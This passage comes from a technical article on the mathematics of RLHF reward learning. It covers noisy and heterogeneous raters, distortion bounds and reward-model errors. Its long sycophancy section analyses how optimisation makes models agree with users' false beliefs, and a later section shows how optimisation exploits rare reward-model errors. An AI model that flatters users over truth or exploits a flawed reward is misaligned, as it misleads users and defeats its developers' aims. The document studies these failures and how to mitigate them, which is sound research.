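The correction works because the expected corrected loss on flipped data equals the ordinary loss on clean data. The comparison contributes $\tilde\ell(m)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $\tilde\ell(-m)$ with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel and the terms in $\ell(m)$ add up to $\ell(m)$. For a single pair, the corrected fit sets $\sigma(m) = (q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which turns the 73% back into 88% and the learned margin back into 2.

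The correction requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the same guarantee therefore takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

The loss also requires the right $\varepsilon$. If the true flip rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, the learned margin is 1.30 instead of 2. Assuming 0.25 gives 3.10. Assuming 0.3 implies a win rate above 100% without flips, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit. The developer cannot estimate the flip rate from comparisons between only two answers, because a high flip rate with a large margin produces the same win rate as a low flip rate with a small margin. With three answers, the developer can in principle estimate it from mismatches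 like the one between 1.97 and 1.32, but only if raters otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Applied to directional errors, the correction backfires. With the length-biased raters above, it raises the longer answer's undeserved 0.41 points to 0.69.

### Raters who differ in ways the model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They imagine a college-advice chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. As with the almond cake, the comparisons don't show how much the minority cares.

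In their model, each rater always chooses the answer with the higher utility for that rater. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. In the population limit, with every pair sampled equally often and no restriction on the rewards, the Bradley–Terry fit minimises

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b) \log \sigma(r(a)-r(b))$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$. Collecting all the terms that contain $r(a)$, and using $p(b,a) = 1-p(a,b)$, gives

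$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = \sum_{b \neq a} \big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - p(a,b)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r(a)-r(b)) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is the answer's Borda score, its total win rate against all other answers. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted a voting rule based on it in the 18th century. The fitted model has to match each answer's total, but it can be wrong about every individual comparison.

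Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to both sides extends the left-hand sum to all answers $c$, including $a$ itself. The sum then equals $G(r(a))$, where $G(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$. Because $G$ is always increasing and is the same for every answer, an answer has a higher learned reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This is Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem. The short proof comes from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that traces the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

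The theorem assumes that a finite minimum exists, but a small ridge penalty on the rewards guarantees one and keeps $G$ increasing. The assumption that pairs are sampled uniformly matters more. If the developer draws both answers independently from some other distribution, Halpern and colleagues' proof still works, but comparisons with common answers get more weight. If the two draws depend on each other, the result no longer holds in general.

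Random flips turn every $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. This shifts and shrinks all Borda scores equally, so the learned order does not change, for any number of answers.

### How a compromise beats the majority's favourite

Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
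|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | – | 0.49 | −0.80 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest learned reward. The fitted rewards imply that 67% of raters would choose B over A, but only 49% do. Tilting at $\beta = 5$ multiplies B's odds against A by 35.

Removing C reverses the result, because A then leads B by $\log(51/49) \approx 0.04$. Everyone prefers B to C, so C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake, and including it in the data would still make B win.

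Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Each extra version adds another comparison, which helps any other answer that does well against it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates. The guarantee for this method assumes that similar answers have similar win rates, which would make raters almost indifferent between B and its copy. Raters here are not indifferent between them, and B stays ahead of A even if B and C share the weight of a single answer.

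A routine choice in data preparation can also change the winner. According to the survey, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. A then wins both of its comparisons outright and gets the highest reward.

Which answer should win depends on how strongly each rater feels, which the rankings don't show. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.2 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 0.6, C at 0.5 and A at 0.4. Average utility is then 0.71 for A and 0.40 for B, so the fit has chosen the worse answer. Suppose instead that the majority values B at 0.9, with A and C unchanged, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The averages become 0.51 for A and 0.95 for B. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so no method could choose correctly in both using the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm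 can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

If raters reported their utilities as numbers on a common scale, least squares would recover each answer's average utility. Comparisons are enough to rank answers correctly by average utility if each rater's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, because the hidden differences between raters then behave like random noise.

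The Borda score counts only how many answers a rater places below a given one, so a small group with extreme preferences cannot dominate the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to such a group could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that the score favours answers acceptable to nearly everyone, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

It also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 51% in the example report the order A, C, B, the scores become 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, so their favourite, A, wins.

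Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts showed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful one that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on the mixture. The researchers also trained a model to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer, which is wide where the two criteria disagree. Scoring answers by the first percentile of this distribution cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68%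 to 66%. The relabelling made the hidden context stronger than in the original data, where the effect may be smaller.

A reward model with too few features can contradict even a unanimous preference. This is impossible with unrestricted rewards, because if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score. Suppose, for example, that the reward depends only on length and most comparisons favour short answers. The fitted reward then gives length a negative weight, so a wrong answer of 100 words gets a higher reward than a correct one of 110, even if everyone prefers the correct one. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that linear rewards can fail in this way under a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

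### When the assumed model of the rater is slightly wrong

The Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people choose, so it matters how strongly errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues constructed a worst case for learning from demonstrations, in which the demonstrator favours the recorded actions far more than the assumed model predicts. This happens only within extremely narrow intervals around those actions, so the overall KL divergence from the assumed model stays small.

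Their bound for smoother cases requires the log-probability of each choice to curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$ as the reward parameters $\theta$ vary. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\theta - \theta^*|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where the KL divergence compares the person's actual behaviour with the model's prediction at the true reward.

A similar bound for comparisons takes only a few lines. Let $L(m)$ be the expected Bradley–Terry loss at margin $m$ when the recorded win rate is $q$. The loss has its minimum at the learned margin $\hat m$, where the model predicts $q$ exactly. At the true margin $\Delta$, the loss is higher by the KL divergence between $q$ and the predicted win rate $\sigma(\Delta)$. If the curvature of $L$ between the two margins is at least $c$, the loss at $\Delta$ must also be higher by at least $\frac{c}{2}(\hat m - \Delta)^2$. Therefore

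$$(\hat m - \Delta)^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With 20% random flips and a true margin of 2, the KL divergence is 0.085 nats and $c$ is 0.105. The actual squared error is 1.03, below the bound of 1.62.

The curvature is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which is very small for large margins and only 0.0025 at a margin of 6. A flip rate of 1%, which amounts to 0.01 nats, then shrinks the learned margin from 6 to 4.4. The model error is about an eighth as large as before, but the reward error is larger. Learned rewards are therefore least reliable for pairs on which raters almost always agree.

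In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate ten human players and used it as the demonstrator. They then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. Reassuringly, the reward error fell as the model improved, with no sign of the worst case. They also found a simple, uncontrived navigation task that breaks the curvature condition, because moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

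Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a learner with the wrong model of human behavior still infers a reward with exactly the right optimal policies. The standard model assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. A learner using it still infers such a reward as long as the demonstrator could take any action and is most likely to take the best ones. A counterpart for comparisons is flipping labels at random with probability below one half, since the better answer remains the likelier choice.

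In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that sets how much future rewards count. But Hong and colleagues bound the model error by a multiple of the error in the discount factor, so a small mistake does little harm. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume the reward has only a few parameters, which the data can identify, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function.

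### How much welfare a single reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much utility is lost by fitting one reward to people who disagree. Each rater has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(a)-u(b)))$. The parameter $\kappa$, written $\beta$ in the paper, sets how reliably raters choose the answer they prefer. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a rater chooses an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best policy within the allowed KL divergence to that of the learned policy.

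Some loss is unavoidable. At $\kappa = 4.6$, let 18.7% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out even, because a few consistent raters cancel many who barely care. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, but the data do not show which one is special. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that, with one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

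$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is 2.34 at $\kappa = 4.6$.

Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. It fits no reward, and instead looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy within the KL limit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a compact version of the key step. For positive differences the logistic curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line joining its values at 0 and $\kappa$. It follows that, for utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

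$$\sigma(\kappa(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac{1}{2}}{\kappa}$$

Let $W$ be the average utility of the Nash policy and $W^*$ the average utility of the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy, so averaging the inequality gives $0 \le \frac{1}{4}W - \ell W^*$. Therefore $W^*/W$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\kappa)$.

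RLHF without a KL limit puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF without this limit is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, which is 5.5 at $\kappa = 4.6$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large.

With a KL limit, RLHF can do exponentially worse. Suppose $\kappa = 10$ and there are three answers. Nearly all raters value *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, but 0.02% value only *b*, at 1. Almost every comparison in the data involves *c*, which usually wins. The minority gives *b* slightly more wins against *c* than *a* has, so the learned reward for *b* is 0.09 higher than for *a*. Suppose also that the reference policy produces *a* and *b* half the time each and *c* almost never, and that the KL limit is $\log 2$ nats. The optimised policy then moves nearly all its probability to *b*, which has an average utility of 0.0002. It could have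 moved to *a* instead, which has an average utility of 0.1, or 500 times as much. In a similar example with $\kappa = 4.6$ and a minority of 4%, the factor is only 5.

The example depends on a severe mismatch between the data and the reference policy. The learned reward of *c* is more than 8 points above that of *b*, so optimising hard enough to favour *b* over *a* by 500 to 1 also multiplies the odds of *c* against *b* by about $e^{550}$. Unless *c* is rarer than *b* by a similar factor in the reference policy, the optimised policy will produce *c*, which nearly everyone likes best.

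Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. The two papers share an author, Haghtalab. In a regime that Oko and colleagues call representative, the distortion grows like $\kappa B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the log-ratio between an answer's probabilities in the data and in the reference policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is proportional to $\kappa$, the best possible up to a constant. They conclude that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

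The two papers agree on the mathematics and differ mainly in which case they treat as typical. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers are close to the favourable case, but those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers may not be. Even in the favourable case, the guarantee applies only to the average over all users, so a minority can still do very badly.

Information about users can reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some restricted models, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Brodkey and colleagues let the policy depend on groups that the developer specifies in advance and that may overlap. Their algorithm approaches the optimal bound $D(\kappa)$ for every group at once, using one comparison per person. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows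 the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

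## Raters who prefer agreement to correction

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that it probably can. It can't, so a good reply corrects the user. But raters may prefer a reply that agrees, and a model trained on their choices may then agree more often. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation increases sycophancy and how the increase depends on the raters' choices.

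### How optimisation changes the answers' properties

Let $g(y)$ be any property of an answer that one can express as a number, such as its length. Exponential tilting and best-of-k selection both multiply each answer's reference probability by a weight $w(y)$. The average weight under the reference policy is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to one. The average of $g$ therefore changes by

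$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, w)$$

For tilting, the weight is $e^{\beta r}/Z$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

For best-of-k selection without ties, the weight is $kU^{k-1}$ and the change is $k\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, U^{k-1})$. Under either method, a property becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to score highly, even if the reward model ignores the property itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) point out in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that biologists know this covariance identity as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of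 a trait.

For sycophancy, let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. Let $p$ be the share of reference answers that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Equivalently, tilting multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

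Suppose 30% of reference answers agree, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. If the answers within each group are all alike, the Bradley–Terry fit gives agreement an extra reward of $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7 and grow by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of $\beta$. The table shows the resulting share of agreeing answers for this bias, a weaker one and a stronger one.

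| $\beta$ | Raters choose agreement 51% of the time | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| 5 | 34% | 76% | 97% |
| 10 | 39% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the truth effectively eliminates amplification, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference policy almost always gives the same kind of answer. This holds only under moderate optimization pressure. If 1% of reference answers agree with the user and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the share of answers that agree rises to 7% at $\beta = 5$ and 37% at $\beta = 10$.

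When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, and the change simplifies to

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r) = \beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Under weak pressure, only the sign of this mean gap matters. In the 60% example, the approximation predicts 38.5% agreement at $\beta = 1$, close to the exact 39.1%. At $\beta = 10$ it predicts an impossible 115%.

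A slight bias can do more harm under best-of-$k$ selection. In the example, every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, so the method returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the $k$ draws agrees. This happens with probability $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 76% for four draws and 97% for ten. The figures are the same whether raters choose agreement 60% or 51% of the time, because the method uses only the ranking of the scores. Real rewards also vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so some corrections outrank some agreeing answers and the shift is smaller.

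### When more pressure reverses the effect

As $\beta$ grows, the highest rewards in each group increasingly influence $m_1$ and $m_0$, so the order of the two can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while most corrections have a reward of 0 and a few score well above 1. Suppose 1% of the corrections score 3, and 30% of reference answers agree, as before. Agreeing answers then score 0.97 higher on average, and agreement rises to 49% at $\beta = 1$. It falls to 39% at $\beta = 2$ and to 0.2% at $\beta = 5$, where the corrections that score 3 make up nearly all answers.

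The result is more worrying if the two groups are swapped, so that every correction scores 1, while 1% of the agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement then falls from 30% to 16% at $\beta = 1$, but reaches 99% at $\beta = 5$. A developer who checked the mean gap, or tested the policy after light training, would expect sycophancy to decline. The rise at $\beta = 5$ comes from the agreeing answers that score 3, which are only 0.3% of the reference answers. This is a small version of the failures that heavy-tailed reward errors cause.

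At each $\beta$, the average of $g$ changes at a rate equal to the covariance of $g$ and $r$ under the current policy. The covariance under the reference policy gives only the initial direction of this change.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To trace the reward gap back to the data, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, each made up of an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ to the same prompt. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters choose agreement:

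$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_0$ are independent draws from the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is well specified, meaning that some reward explains every comparison exactly. Then, in the population limit, the difference between the learned rewards of two answers equals the log-odds that raters choose the first over the second. Averaging over mixed pairs gives $B = \bar r_1 - \bar r_0$, so under weak pressure, agreement increases exactly when $B$ is positive.

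Even if raters choose agreement over correction most of the time, the average log-odds can still favor correction, because a few near-certain choices can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall. The log-odds of choosing agreement are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so the average is −0.09, which favors correction.

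This protection disappears almost at once as pressure increases. Tilting suppresses the absurd answers, and the remaining agreeing answers score higher than corrections. If 30% of reference answers agree, the share of agreeing answers falls only while $\beta$ is below about 0.1, and it reaches 37% at $\beta = 1$.

Strong preferences protect against agreement much better when they favor excellent corrections. Suppose all agreeing answers are alike, 90% of corrections lose to them 60% of the time, and the other 10% of corrections win 99% of the time. Raters again choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, and $B$ is again −0.09, but agreement now drops to 4% at $\beta = 1$ and keeps falling. Two datasets with the same majority and the same $B$ can therefore lead to opposite results.

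If no single reward explains the comparisons, the fit matches only each answer's total win rate (its Borda score), and $B$ can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which raters' preferences among four answers form a cycle. $B$ is 0.32, but the fitted reward is on average 0.07 lower for answers that agree.

They also prove a bound on this error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute difference between the actual and the fitted win rates on mixed pairs, and suppose all these rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In that range, log-odds change by at most $1/(\delta(1-\delta))$ per unit of probability, so

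$$\bar r_1 - \bar r_0 \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $B = 0.41$ and win rates between 20% and 80%, the mean gap is certain to be positive if the average error is below 6.5 percentage points. With win rates between 5% and 95%, this guarantee requires an average error below 1.9 points.

### Why raters might prefer agreement

The bias favors whatever belief the user expresses. It can therefore be positive for prompts on opposite sides of the same debate, so a developer can't remove it by including equal numbers of prompts from each side.

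Shapira and colleagues suggest two explanations. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they do not test this. The conjecture matters in practice because chatbot users already compare pairs of answers to their own questions, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes.

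The closest evidence comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade how much answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. When one answer in a pair agreed more than the other, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. They preferred it 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The 60% in the worked example is therefore realistic as an overall preference for agreement. But these averages include many prompts on which the user was right, and the preference was often strongest on those prompts.

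The datasets differed most on moral claims that the grader judged invalid. On these claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, raters and instructions. A proper test would have the prompt's author and independent raters judge the same answers.

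### Tests on reward models and trained policies

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers to factual questions. Each prompt combined a question with either a user's mistaken guess or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

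They then drew new answers from a different language model and applied best-of-k selection. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with the number of draws on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it was trained from.

These results support the link between a reward gap and behaviour, but not the claim that biased raters caused the gap. The agreeing answers came from an instruction to support the user, and the correcting answers from an instruction to put accuracy first. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging or confident language. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guessed the chatbot's favourite colour.

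Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance formula more strictly in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They edited reward models to change how much they rewarded headers, lists and other features, and used covariances to forecast how a policy would respond. All 20 forecasts whose direction was the same for every starting policy were right. For headers, list markers and length, the forecasts explained 82% of the response after 200 training steps.

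The policy had moved only about a fifth to a quarter as far as the formula implies for an exactly optimised policy. Shapira and colleagues' model assumes exact optimisation, so its percentages for a given $\beta$ may be too high for real training, even when the direction is right. Some forecasts also became wrong as training continued. Wang and colleagues forecast how each edit would affect the gap between the proxy reward and the scores of stronger reward models. Their ranking of the edits was nearly correct after 30 steps, but the actual ranking had reversed by step 200.

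Sycophancy can also grow when the reward is accurate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, which was right in a fixed share of cases. In a separate test, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect was close to zero. Adding up the covariances from every training step reproduced the final change to within 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

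Honest raters could produce a sycophantic model if most users in the data are right. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so a habit of agreeing that is rewarded on most prompts can carry over to the rest. This could not happen in Shapira and colleagues' model, because they optimise each prompt separately, and an accurate reward can then only reduce agreement with a wrong suggestion.

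Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that training can also make a model more sycophantic when the data doesn't favour agreement. Direct preference optimisation made OLMo 3, an open language model, abandon correct answers more often after the user objected, raising the rate from 12% to 32%. Yet the preferred answers in the training data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time, which should have taught the model to correct users.

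In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut this to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues conclude that the student learned to behave like the large model from many small differences between the two models' answers, none of them visibly sycophantic. The mixed-pair statistic doesn't capture this effect because it measures only whether each answer agrees.

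Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges. But an AI judge can have the same bias if its instructions reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some rubrics rewarded answers for validating the user's views. The researchers chose 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with emphasis and 36.9% with suppression. Among 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

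### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Agreement returns to its share under the reference policy when $e^{-\beta\lambda}m_1 = m_0$, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

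In the 60% example, the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.41 at every $\beta$, which exactly cancels the reward that the raters' bias added. In the example where 1% of agreeing answers score 3, $\lambda$ is zero at $\beta = 1$ and 1.08 at $\beta = 5$, so a developer who set the penalty at $\beta = 1$ would set it too low for $\beta = 5$.

The corrected policy is also the closest one, in KL divergence, to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. The divergence has two parts, one for the split between agreeing and correcting answers and one for the probabilities within each group. The second part is zero because the penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The first is smallest when the share of agreeing answers is as close to its uncorrected value as the limit allows, which is the reference share. The corrected policy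 therefore keeps other preferences, such as those for clearer agreeing answers or clearer corrections. It also keeps the sycophancy of the reference policy, because the penalty only returns agreement to 30%.

A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single $\lambda$ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This keeps average agreement across those prompts from rising, but it can still rise on some if it falls on others. They did not test whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder methods.

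Either version requires a way to detect agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Without the second, the penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer conveys it through emphasis or omission.

Detection errors matter more as pressure grows. Suppose the detector misses a random 10% of agreeing answers and never flags a correction. In the 60% example at $\beta = 5$, the penalty of 0.41 leaves agreement at 42%, compared with 30% under perfect detection. The detector misses nearly half of the remaining agreeing answers. A larger penalty can bring the share below 30%, but at $\beta = 10$ even an unlimited penalty leaves it at 71%, all from undetected answers.

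*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice. Its reward combines separate grades for different qualities, so it can penalise sycophancy directly. The penalty made three models less sensitive to the user's opinion when they evaluated a text the user had praised or criticised, including kinds of text absent from training. Some sensitivity remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score. In those cases, even a large penalty favours the more sycophantic answer.

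## A reward model that is accurate on its data but wrong where the policy goes

A reward model that wrongly scores only a few answers can still misdirect training, because optimisation makes the overrated answers more common. This can happen even when the raters are unbiased and the reward model does well on every test that uses the reference policy's answers.

### How a rare error takes over

Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores 99.99% of the reference policy's answers correctly. It scores the other 0.01% at 10, perhaps because their format is rare in the training data. The mean squared error is only $0.0001 \times 10^2 = 0.01$.

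Tilting at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the weight of the overrated answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Their share of the output becomes

$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{10}}{0.0001\,e^{10} + 0.9999} \approx \frac{2.20}{3.20} \approx 69\%$$

The average proxy reward rises from 0.001 to 6.9, while the true reward does not change. As in the earlier toy case with 1% of bad answers, average error under the reference policy does not control true reward under the optimised policy.

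An ordinary test would probably miss the problem, because 90% of random samples of 1,000 reference answers contain no overrated ones. Requiring a lower mean squared error does not help much either. A region with share $p$ that the model overrates by $\Delta$ makes up more than half of the output once $\beta\Delta$ exceeds $\log((1-p)/p)$. At $\beta = 1$, a region with one answer in a million reaches half if it is overrated by 13.8, which adds only 0.0002 to the mean squared error. If all scores lie within a 10-point range, a region needs a share of at least 0.0045% to reach half at $\beta = 1$, so a mean squared error below about 0.0045 rules this out. At $\beta = 2$, ruling it out requires a mean squared error below about 0.0000002.

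### From prediction error to policy loss

Let $e(y) = r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the reward model's error and $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the factor by which optimisation changes an answer's probability. The average error under the optimised policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]}$$

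*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this bound to separate two causes of failure. The first factor, the coverage coefficient, measures how far the policy has moved from the training distribution and equals 1 before optimisation. The second factor is the root mean squared error on that distribution. In the example above, the coefficient is 69 and the root mean squared error is 0.1. Their product, 6.9, equals the actual average error, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

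A change in prompts has a similar effect. Suppose a kind of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data but 25% of users' prompts. The coefficient is then 2.6 before any optimisation. Tang and colleagues show that the coefficients for prompts and answers multiply in the bound.

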